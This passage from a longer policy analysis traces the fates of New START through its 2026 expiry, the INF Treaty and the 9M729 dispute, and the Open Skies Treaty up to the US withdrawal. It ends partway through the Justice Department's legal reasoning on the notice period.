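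Both sides used these rights almost fully. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that each carried out all eighteen of its inspections in 2011. By February 1, 2023, they had made 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications and held 19 meetings of the treaty's consultative commission, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. Nine full years at the maximum rate would come to 324 inspections, so inspections must have continued at nearly the same rate after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the Pentagon stopped most other military contacts. Both countries also met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

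### Extension with two days to spare

New START was to last ten years, and the two governments could extend it by up to five more. The Obama administration considered an extension in 2016 but never raised it with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). Donald Trump did little about extending the treaty for three years. Late in 2020 he offered a short extension if Russia would freeze its warheads and accept new verification measures, but Russia refused.

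When Joe Biden took office on January 20, 2021, New START was sixteen days from expiring. He and Putin agreed to extend it by the full five years, and their governments completed the extension on February 3. Biden did not need the Senate's approval because the treaty it approved in 2010 already allowed the extension. The treaty could be extended only once, so keeping legal limits after February 5, 2026, would take a new agreement.

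By then the inspections had stopped. Washington and Moscow paused them together in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States ended its part of the pause in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and on August 8 it told Moscow that a team was coming. Russia promptly declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The State Department replied that Russian inspectors were free to come, and that the treaty's exemption was meant for specific problems at specific bases. In November Russia called off a meeting of the consultative commission four days before it was to begin.

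### Suspension

On February 21, 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START but not withdrawing from it. The treaty has a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension, so the Russian foreign ministry relied on general treaty law. It accused the United States of a material breach and argued that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. Washington called the suspension legally invalid, so it considered every notice Russia failed to send a new violation.

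The United States then withheld its own data, and in June it also stopped sending daily notifications. It called these steps countermeasures, meaning otherwise unlawful acts intended to push the other side back into compliance. Both governments had now stopped carrying out most of the treaty, which Russia said was suspended and the United States said was fully in force.

Russia still promised to stay under the numerical limits, and it seems largely to have done so. Its last declaration, for September 1, 2022, showed 540 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,549 warheads, one warhead below the maximum. After that, the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. The State Department (2025) told Congress that it could not certify Russia as complying, mainly because of the missing inspections, notifications and meetings. Its finding on the numbers, as quoted by the Federation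 of American Scientists, was milder: Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of 2024.

That is a fairly good result for a ceiling without inspectors during a major war, but it doesn't show that the ceiling would have lasted. Russia was already at the limit and may have had no plans to go higher, so it may have given up nothing by promising to stay within it.

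### The offer of September 2025

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me," but his government never formally replied. In January he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). It expired on February 5, 2026. The same day, Trump called it badly negotiated and said that American experts should work on a better one.

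Also on February 5, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine had discussed observing the limits for another six months while they worked on a new deal. Later accounts look contradictory. Lewis and Stein spoke of a handshake deal. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the discussions, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, found no US official who would confirm them. In RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires* (2026), Peskov said that both sides "will act responsibly" and start negotiating soon, but did not mention a numerical limit or a time period.

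The most likely explanation is that the negotiators discussed a six-month arrangement that neither president approved. That would explain how Washington could deny having made a gentlemen's agreement without contradicting either Axios or Peskov. Later events fit this explanation. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on February 11 that Moscow had reason to believe the Americans would stay within the limits for now, which suggests that he had no firm commitment from them. In July his deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Washington had refused to observe the limits voluntarily, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. The six months would have ended in early August, and on August 5 another Russian newspaper, Kommersant, reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

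### Should Washington have accepted?

The American case against accepting begins with China, which built freely while New START limited the United States and Russia. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026." He also complained that New START did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

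The other part of the case is Russia's record. Rubio argued that Moscow had made the treaty unworkable in 2023. Thomas Wright, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, thought the United States should not have kept to the limits after that without getting inspections back. Putin's offer would have continued the limits without inspections, and also without the treaty's definitions. Lewis, who favors arms control, said on his podcast that Russia could "basically do whatever it wants" under such a deal.

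Those who wanted to accept the offer did not think highly of it either, but they thought having no limits would be worse. Gottemoeller warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told the Council on Foreign Relations that she did not understand why anyone expected Russia and China not to match an American increase. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, argued that losing inspections would raise costs, because intelligence estimates become wider and commanders who must plan for the high end of a range ask for more weapons.

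The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how quickly each side could deploy more warheads. The fastest way is to return stored weapons to bombers, which would take days or weeks. The United States has up to 800 such weapons. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but this would take many months because each boat has to return to port. Increasing the number on its land-based missiles from 400 to at most 800 would take longer. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to submarines and hundreds to bombers. If both countries added as many as possible, each deployed arsenal could nearly double.

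These estimates weaken the case for refusing a *one-year* pledge. The argument about China is serious, but it concerns the 2030s. Under the pledge, the Pentagon could still have spent most of 2026 preparing submarines and missiles to carry more warheads without loading them. Refusing has not brought China any closer to a treaty, either. China's disarmament ambassador replied to DiNanno that it would not join negotiations "at this stage." Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association, had warned that insisting on three-way talks could become an excuse for doing nothing with Russia.

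But accepting the pledge would also have brought little benefit. The pledge would have expired in February 2027, leaving the dispute about China and inspections unresolved. The extra year would have helped only if the two governments had used it to negotiate, which they had failed to do in the previous five years.

### From expiry to Shenzhen

Nobody outside the two governments can be certain whether both countries are still within New START's limits. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July that the United States had not announced an increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to make one quickly. He also said that Washington was prepared to convert some of its aircraft back to nuclear use. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen the launch tubes that the Navy had closed on its submarines to comply with New START. Lewis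 pointed out in February that submarines could go to sea with more warheads without the Russians knowing.

In June, Ryabkov told a Moscow forum that he saw "certain signals" of American interest in discussing strategic weapons but that no talks were under way, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. In September, Russia's foreign ministry said that the conditions for talks did not yet exist, according to Vedomosti.

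The Shenzhen summit of November 19 then produced a vow against nuclear war and an undated promise of a dialogue on nuclear risks. Both appear only in the last of four points in the full text, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The other three are about reforming the United Nations, supplying more fuel and restraining the International Criminal Court. The nuclear point also includes the spread of nuclear weapons as a subject for dialogue but sets no limits or agenda. Lewis notes that the five recognized nuclear powers said nearly the same thing in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and that only the promised dialogue is new.

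In another small change, Xi Jinping's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese wanted him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their buildup, so the condition may have been missing only from the published text.

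Lewis has proposed that the dialogue discuss a pledge by each president to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, New START's old limit, as long as the others did. All three countries are already under it. The last figures that Washington and Moscow exchanged, for September 2022, were 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia. Lewis puts China at about 492, or 642 if it filled every silo. Satellites can count missiles and bombers, so the pledge would not require inspectors. It would not limit warheads, so China could keep adding them, as both superpowers did after 1972. Lewis accepts this and wants the pledge mainly to gain time for talks.

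### What a fixed term does

An agreement with a fixed term ends if nobody acts, while one with no end date continues. Bush had to give notice, state his reasons and defeat a lawsuit to leave the ABM Treaty. Trump did not have to do any of this when New START expired in February 2026, or even answer Putin's offer to keep observing its limits for another year.

New START came up for renewal in early February 2021 mostly by accident, because its ten-year term began on the day the two governments exchanged their ratification papers. If their legislatures had finished a month earlier, the treaty would have come up for renewal in early January, while Trump was still president and still setting conditions that Russia rejected, and Biden would probably have inherited nothing to extend. The terms of the other agreements ran out under Carter in 1977, Reagan at the end of 1985 and Obama in 2009. Reagan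 had campaigned against the agreement that ran out during his presidency, and Trump had been calling for a different agreement from New START since his first term.

An extension also needs the other government's consent, which gives each side something to bargain with. Russia could turn down Trump's conditions in 2020 because it expected a better offer from Biden. By 2026 the Americans thought they could do better by waiting.

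Negotiators had reasons to accept fixed terms. Generals do not want to promise in 2010 how many missiles their country will need in 2050, and senators and Duma members approve a ceiling more readily if it will expire. A deadline can also force people to negotiate, and the approaching end of START I is the main reason New START exists. But this worked only once, when both presidents wanted a treaty, and even then New START took effect fourteen months after START I expired.

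If New START had renewed automatically, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement does, it would have continued past 2026 unless Trump or Putin gave notice to end it. Trump might well have done so, since he disliked the treaty and had left two others in his first term, but he would have had to make that decision.

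## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 to 2019

Unlike New START, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had no expiry date. By 1991 both countries had met its main requirement by destroying all their missiles in the class it banned. The treaty ended in August 2019, after Russia had secretly built a new missile of that class and the United States had spent more than five years trying to get Moscow to admit it.

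The treaty began as a response to Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. In the late 1970s Moscow began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most NATO countries but not the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), some European leaders doubted that an American president would answer an attack on them if Moscow could then strike American cities. In December 1979 NATO agreed to put 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in five European countries from 1983, and to offer Moscow talks in the meantime. In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed canceling the deployment if Moscow gave up all its intermediate-range missiles.

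Nearly three million people across Europe protested against American missiles in October 1983. The United States deployed them anyway, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. The talks resumed in March 1985, and two years later Mikhail Gorbachev essentially accepted Reagan's offer. The two leaders signed the treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987.

### What the treaty banned

The treaty barred both countries from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and from having launchers for them. The ban covered conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, so nobody had to work out which kind a missile carried. It did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft.

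The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the distance of its longest test flight. It defined the range of a cruise missile, which can turn and circle, as the distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel. A short test flight therefore proved little about a cruise missile's legal range.

A total ban is easier to check than a cap. If a treaty lets each side keep 100 mobile missiles and a satellite photographs one on a forest road, that missile may be one of the legal hundred. To find out, inspectors would have to count all the others at about the same time. Under a ban, the same photograph proves a violation. A ban also ends the test flights, crew training and production that a legal force would need, so a cheater has less lawful activity with which to disguise a violation.

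The treaty's ban covered only ground-launched missiles, so a country could still cheat by passing off a banned missile as a naval one. Both countries could keep building cruise missiles for ships and aircraft, and could even test them on land if the launcher was fixed in place, used only for tests and distinguishable from the launchers an army would use.

### Destruction and inspections

By the June 1991 deadline the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States had destroyed 846, for a total of 2,692. Both countries could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other uses.

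The treaty was the first between the two countries to rely on inspectors as well as satellites. In 1988 inspectors checked each side's declared numbers at its bases. After that, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors living outside one missile plant in the other country, the Americans at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah.

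The treaty's consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, worked out the details of these visits. It met 26 times in thirteen years and agreed on 16 amendments to the inspection rules, according to the US government's International Information Programs.

The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. From then on, each government had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence to check the other's compliance.

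### Moscow's second thoughts

Russia came to regret the ban. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* reports that, according to Russian media, Defense Minister Sergei Ivanov asked his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, in 2005 how he would view a Russian withdrawal. In 2006 Ivanov called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. He later told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted intermediate-range missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, none of which the treaty bound. In October 2007 Vladimir Putin proposed opening the treaty to every country. The United States and Russia jointly supported the idea at the United Nations, but no other country signed up.

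Russia could have left on six months' notice, but that would also have freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement published by his office, Coats said Russia had wanted to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built a banned force. This is an American reading of Russian motives, but it explains why Russia stayed in a treaty it disliked.

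### The 9M729

The missile in dispute was the 9M729, a cruise missile from the Novator design bureau that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Coats said that Russia first flew it well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile, and then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range army missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile with a banned range.

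| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile, according to US intelligence |
| 2008 | Flight tests begin |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | US officials raise them with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation |
| November 2016 | The Special Verification Commission meets |
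| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The commission meets again; the Trump administration announces a plan to save the treaty |
| October 2018 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| February 2019 | Both countries suspend the treaty; Washington gives notice |
| August 2, 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |

Republican senators suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet about a Russian cruise missile in 2010 to get New START through the Senate. Rose Gottemoeller, by then a senior State Department official, told Congress that analysts had seen the missile in 2008 but learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched. Her account fits Coats's description of how Russia ran the tests. It does not explain why the administration told Congress of its concerns in 2011 but apparently waited until 2013 to raise them with Moscow.

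The 2014 finding named no missile and gave no evidence. Outside experts guessed at three other missiles. Then, in November 2017, Christopher Ford, a White House official, named the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests the two-part test program helps explain Obama's silence, because there may have been no single test that proved the violation. Washington also had to protect its method of detection. Coats said Russian officials kept demanding more information to learn how the Americans had found out.

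### Why Obama stayed

Obama wrote to Putin in July 2014 proposing talks on how Russia could return to compliance. His officials argued that the treaty still served the United States and its allies, while the Pentagon studied possible military responses. Leaving would have freed Russia to deploy intermediate-range missiles openly, and the United States had no comparable land-based missile ready.

In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that exposing the program had restrained Russia, which had not yet deployed the missile. Russia deployed it a year later. Exposure may have delayed the deployment, but Russia did not back down as American officials had wanted.

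The United States lost little at first by staying in the treaty. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in early 2017 that Russia would not gain a significant military advantage from its violation, but he warned that the violation could undermine other arms agreements if nobody responded.

### Russia's denials and counter-charges

Russia denied that the missile existed until Ford named it as the 9M729. It then admitted having the missile but said its range was too short to violate the treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometers in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

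Moscow also accused the United States of three violations. It objected to American target rockets used in missile defense tests, some of which flew about 1,000 kilometers. The treaty allowed older rocket stages for research, however, and the targets had never carried weapons. Russia also said that armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. The wording partly supports this, but the Pentagon replied that drones are reusable aircraft that return to base.

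Russia's strongest complaint concerned a missile defense site in Romania, which the United States declared operational in May 2016. The site fires interceptors from a version of the Mk-41, the launcher that American warships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia said that the site could therefore launch Tomahawks from land. The United States replied that the Romanian version lacked the necessary software and fire-control equipment, and that it did not meet the treaty's definition of a prohibited launcher because nobody had ever tested it with a ground-launched cruise missile.

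The United States probably had the better legal argument, but Russia's worry that the American launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks was reasonable. Unlike earlier arms agreements, the INF Treaty did not require visible differences between similar systems built for different purposes. On August 18, 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 on land in California. The test showed that the Mk-41, though designed for ships, could fire a Tomahawk from land, but it did not prove that the launchers in Romania could do the same.

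### The exit

On October 20, 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. On December 4, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. NATO's foreign ministers agreed that day that the 9M729 broke the treaty, though in October NATO's secretary general had called a violation only the "most plausible assessment."

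American and Russian officials met in Geneva on January 15, 2019. According to press reports, the Russians offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range if the Americans showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, who led the American side, said that no one could confirm how far a missile flew by looking at it. A week later Russia displayed the missile's canister to reporters and foreign officers, but the United States and its NATO allies stayed away.

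The United States suspended the treaty on February 2, 2019, and gave notice of withdrawal. Putin suspended it for Russia the same day. Washington based its suspension on Russia's material breach but withdrew under the treaty's ordinary withdrawal clause. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal. Woolf (2019), in *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, quotes two Democratic representatives, Adam Smith and Jim Cooper, who called the withdrawal a "free pass for violating" the treaty.

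### Cheating, China or hostility to arms control?

The official reason for the US withdrawal was Russian cheating, and the evidence for it is good. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine is a party to the war, but its account matches what NATO concluded in 2018.

Russian cheating alone doesn't explain the timing of the US withdrawal, though. When Trump announced it in October 2018, the United States had been publicly accusing Russia of violating the treaty for four years, and an American general had confirmed the deployment in March 2017. In December 2017, Under Secretary of State Thomas Shannon still called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability." The public evidence changed little between his statement and Trump's announcement.

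China had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia. Admiral Harry Harris, then the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had joined. Worry about China's missiles later led the United States to insist on including China in any successor to New START. But in December 2017 the Trump administration promised to stop research on a new missile if Russia complied, and Pompeo's ultimatum a year later also depended only on Russia. Neither makes much sense if the main aim was to build missiles against China, unless officials were sure that Russia would refuse.

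The timing of the US exit best fits the arrival of officials who disliked the treaty regardless of Russia's violation. John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018, six months before the US announced it would withdraw. In 2014 he and the law professor John Yoo had written an article titled "An Obsolete Treaty Even Before Russia Cheated." According to The Diplomat, his appointment is a simpler explanation for the exit than the violation.

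But others besides Bolton were also pushing against the treaty. In 2017 Congress ordered the Pentagon to start a program for a ground-launched missile of the banned range. The House had wanted to go further and declare the United States no longer bound by the ban if the president found that Russia had broken it. Mattis, who had defended the treaty, called the situation "untenable" early in October 2018.

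Russia's violation was probably the main reason the treaty ended. Without it, Trump could still have legally withdrawn, but allies would have wanted to keep the treaty and the United States would have had no missile program under way. Bolton's arrival explains why Trump announced the withdrawal in 2018 and not later. China made withdrawal more attractive to the Pentagon. If Bolton had never taken the job, the treaty might have lasted until Joe Biden took office, but Biden would have inherited a ban that only the United States was obeying.

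### What each side has deployed since

By 2019 Russia had four battalions of the 9M729, and it may since have added a fifth, according to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang 2025). After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned range in any region until the United States did. NATO rejected the offer because the 9M729 was already in place. In October 2020 Putin proposed inspections to show that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for visits to the American sites in Romania and Poland. In January 2022 Washington said it was willing to discuss limits on missiles of the banned range, but it broke off talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

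Russia's foreign ministry ended the moratorium on August 4, 2025, blaming steps toward the "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and Asia, TASS reported. The announcement changed little, since Russia had already fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine. Later that month Ryabkov said the moratorium had never covered research and that Russia had used the time to build "a fairly substantial arsenal," according to Reuters. The chronology in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* ends with the stationing of the Oreshnik in Belarus. *Russia plans to test new ballistic missile with 800-kilometer range* (Heins, 2026) reports a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russia is about to test another missile that the treaty would have banned.

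The main American system is Typhon, a mobile launcher based on the Mk-41 that can fire Tomahawks. The army took it to the Philippines in 2024 and to Japan in September 2025, and Beijing protested the Japanese deployment (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army’s Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). In February 2026 Washington agreed to send the Philippines more launchers, according to Gomez (2026), *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*. CNN Indonesia's *Jaga-jaga Ancaman Negara Ini, AS Pasang Sistem Rudal Typhon di Jepang* (2026) reported in June that the United States would also install Typhon at a base in Japan.

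Europe has had fewer US missile deployments. In 2024 Biden agreed to station a Typhon unit in Germany temporarily. The Trump administration effectively shelved the plan in May 2026, which Defense Minister Boris Pistorius said would reopen a gap in Germany's defenses (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz then arranged to buy Tomahawks and Typhon launchers for Germany's own forces (Reuters, *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability*, July 2026). But Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) cites internal documents that put the first German Tomahawk in 2031, two years later than planned.

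Smith and Cooper were therefore partly right about Europe. Russia kept its missiles and built more, and the United States has stationed no Typhon launchers there to match them. In Asia, leaving the treaty gave Washington a weapon it has used to reassure allies, though China has objected each time.

### Could inspectors have settled it?

The original inspections would probably have missed the 9M729 even if they had continued after 2001. Inspectors could visit only the sites the treaty listed, and the Americans at Votkinsk were monitoring a plant that assembled ballistic missiles, not Novator's cruise missiles. American inspectors were in Russia from 2011 to 2020 under New START, but that treaty gave them no right to inspect shorter-range missiles.

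Different inspections could have answered more of the questions. Thompson was right that a display proves little about range, but a cruise missile's range under the treaty depended on its fuel, engine and weight, which inspectors could have measured if Russia had let them choose a missile and open it. They could also have checked Russia's claim that the 9M729 was longer than a similar legal missile only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. The negotiators could have required notice of every test of a naval missile from land and a chance to examine the missile first. That would have made it much harder for Russia to pass off an army missile as a naval one.

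The launchers in Romania would have been easier to check. Inspectors could have checked whether they lacked fire-control equipment, but not how quickly the Americans could install it. Washington had little to lose by allowing such inspections, and the Congressional Research Service thought extra steps to reassure Russia might be politically useful.

Russia would have had to accept any new inspections, and a government hiding a violation had good reason to refuse. But a refusal in 2009 or 2010 would have given American officials something to show their allies, who did not fully accept the accusation until December 2018.

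The Special Verification Commission went unused for years and then failed to resolve the dispute. Either country could call a meeting without the other's consent, but the United States, which began raising its concerns with Russia in May 2013, did not call one until October 2016. At the meeting that November, both sides repeated their complaints and settled nothing. Russia deployed the missile within weeks. A second meeting, in December 2017, ended with a joint statement supporting the treaty, but Russia still denied the violation.

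An earlier meeting might not have gone better. The commission could resolve a technical dispute only if both governments shared their data, but Washington wanted to protect its intelligence and Moscow did not want to reveal details of the missile. The Soviet Union had given up the illegal Krasnoyarsk radar because it wanted a treaty on long-range weapons, and the United States had no similar inducement to offer in 2016. Still, an early meeting would have had the advantage of coming while Russia could end the violation by canceling a test program. After December 2016, it would have had to disband units already in the field.

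## The Open Skies Treaty, 1992 to 2021

The Open Skies Treaty let American and Russian crews photograph each other's whole country from the air, though with fairly ordinary cameras, whereas inspectors under the INF Treaty and New START looked at particular missiles at listed sites. Like the hotline, Open Skies was a risk-reduction agreement that limited no weapons, but it did not last. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2020, Joe Biden declined to rejoin, and Russia left in 2021.

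In 1955, before either country had spy satellites, Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's unarmed planes fly over their territory, making it harder for either side to prepare a surprise attack unseen. Moscow considered such flights espionage and thought the Americans had more to gain from them, so it refused. George H.W. Bush revived the plan in May 1989, partly to test whether Mikhail Gorbachev's promises of openness were serious. According to Woolf's 2019 testimony to Congress, *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty*, negotiators first planned a deal between the two Cold War alliances. In 1991 they changed it to an agreement among individual countries, and the aim shifted from testing Moscow to building trust across Europe.

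About two dozen countries signed the treaty in Helsinki on March 24, 1992. The Senate approved it the next year, though its Foreign Relations Committee expected only "marginal direct benefit" for the United States, which already had good satellites. The treaty took effect on January 1, 2002, less than three weeks after George W. Bush gave notice that he was leaving the ABM Treaty.

### A flight over Russia

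Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights, loosely scaled to its size. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two to four for the smallest members. A country could make no more flights than it had to accept. Demand was much lower than the quotas. *The Open Skies Treaty*, an early Congressional Research Service report, put the first year's plan at nine American flights, eight of them over Russia and Belarus, and four foreign flights over the United States.

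Under the text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), if Canada wanted to use one of its flights over Russia, it had to notify Russia and every other member at the same time, at least 72 hours before its plane landed. When the plane arrived, Russian inspectors checked its camera covers. The crew could remove these only from outside the plane, so they could not take pictures on the way in. Russia could also insist that the Canadians use a Russian plane.

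The Canadians then handed over a plan giving the route and altitude. The route could cross any point in Russia, including closed military airspace. The Russians had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, for example because of bad weather, but no change could put a place out of view. The flight could start 24 hours after the Canadians submitted the plan, and the whole visit had to end within 96 hours. The plane could not circle over one spot.

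At least two Russian monitors and an interpreter flew along, with one more monitor for each sensor console. The best cameras the treaty allowed could separate objects 30 centimeters apart, enough to tell a tank from a truck, according to Bush's (1992) *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Treaty on Open Skies*. Infrared scanners could separate objects 50 centimeters apart, and radar three meters. All the equipment had to be commercially available to every member. The plane had to stay above a minimum height, because flying lower would have sharpened the pictures.

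After the flight, the crew sealed the film while both sides watched. Canada kept the original, Russia got a copy, and any other member could order copies, so a small country with no planes or satellites could see the same images.

The host had about four days between the first notice and the flight, enough time to halt a sensitive exercise or move a new aircraft into a hangar, but not to hide an army gathering on a border. The treaty was therefore useful mainly for warning of such buildups. It also let a member invite a flight over its own territory at short notice. Ukraine did so in 2014, when American and other crews flew along its border to watch the Russian troops on the other side, and again in December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait.

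By October 2019 the treaty had 34 members and they had made about 1,500 flights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), the United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States.

### Kaliningrad, Georgia and Hawaii

Flights over Russia could cover up to 5,500 kilometers, but Russia limited flights over heavily armed Kaliningrad to 500 kilometers, reportedly after a Polish flight in 2014 lingered there and disrupted commercial air traffic. Kaliningrad is so small that crews could still see its bases within that limit, but the treaty's members had already decided that no country could shorten its maximum flight distance.

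The second dispute was about Georgia. The treaty kept planes ten kilometers away from the border of any country that was not a member. Georgia was a member, but after fighting a war with it in 2008, Russia recognized two Georgian regions, South Ossetia and Abkhazia, as independent states. Neither had joined the treaty, so Russia barred flights within ten kilometers of them. If other members had accepted this, they would have been treating the regions as countries. Russia later offered to lift the ban if Georgia ended its suspension of Russian flights.

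The United States retaliated by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and closing two air bases where Russian crews had stayed. In 2018 it also blocked Russia's new digital cameras, although they met the treaty's limits on resolution. It could do this alone because the treaty's Open Skies Consultative Commission approved new equipment only by consensus. Washington dropped its objection late that year, and the delayed flights resumed in 2019.

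In September 2019, Russia refused to let an American and Canadian crew fly over a large military exercise. But by March 2020, Russia had allowed a flight near Kaliningrad and said it would be more willing to allow flights over exercises, according to James Gilmore, the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. His remarks appear in a footnote to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), an article in the American Journal of International Law. So the members could bargain over flight distances and exercises. The Georgian dispute was harder to settle because it was about where Georgia's borders were.

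### Did satellites make the flights pointless?

Critics such as Senator Tom Cotton argued that the Pentagon was wasting money on the flights because American satellites took better pictures. The two American planes were nearly 60 years old and often broke down. In 2017 the United States completed only 64 percent of its scheduled flights over Russia. Some officers also thought Russia's flights over the United States helped it make up for weaknesses in its satellites.

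European governments replied that most members had no such satellites. Washington was unlikely to show them its secret images, and a country that bought commercial ones could not be sure that nobody had altered them. Everyone knew when and where the crew had taken an Open Skies picture, and the country in the picture had the same copy. Defense Secretary James Mattis accepted much of this argument in 2018. He told Congress that the treaty helped the United States and its allies, and ordered work on replacing the planes.

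The critics' two arguments also weaken each other. If commercial satellites could replace the flights for Europeans, they could replace them for Russia too, so ending the flights would deny Russia little. The critics were right that the United States got little new information from the flights, but the Senate knew that when it approved the treaty.

### Skipping the 120 days

By 2019 members of Congress from both parties feared that Trump would leave the treaty. The House passed a measure that would have cut off Pentagon money for a withdrawal unless the administration met certain conditions. The final law, section 1234 of the defense act for 2020, was weaker. It required the secretaries of state and defense to tell Congress, at least 120 days before notifying the other treaty countries, that leaving served national security and that they had consulted those countries. When Trump signed the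 act in December 2019, he wrote that he would follow such provisions only where they were consistent with his constitutional powers.

On May 21, 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States was leaving the treaty. He listed the Russian restrictions and accused Moscow of using the flights to choose targets. The administration published little evidence for the targeting charge. When reporters asked about one of the allegations, Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, conceded that it was "not a violation per se," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. The next day, the United States notified the other members, and Pompeo and Defense Secretary Mark Esper wrote to Congress, giving the assurances the law required but not the 120 days' notice.

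Justice Department lawyers had advised that the waiting period was unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) sets out their reasoning:

1. The treaty gave the United States a right to leave on six months' notice.
2. Under the Constitution, the president carries out treaties and alone speaks for the country to other governments.
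3. To use the right to leave, someone has to send those governments a message, so only the president can decide whether and when to send it.
4. A law that makes him wait controls when he speaks, and Congress has no power to do that.

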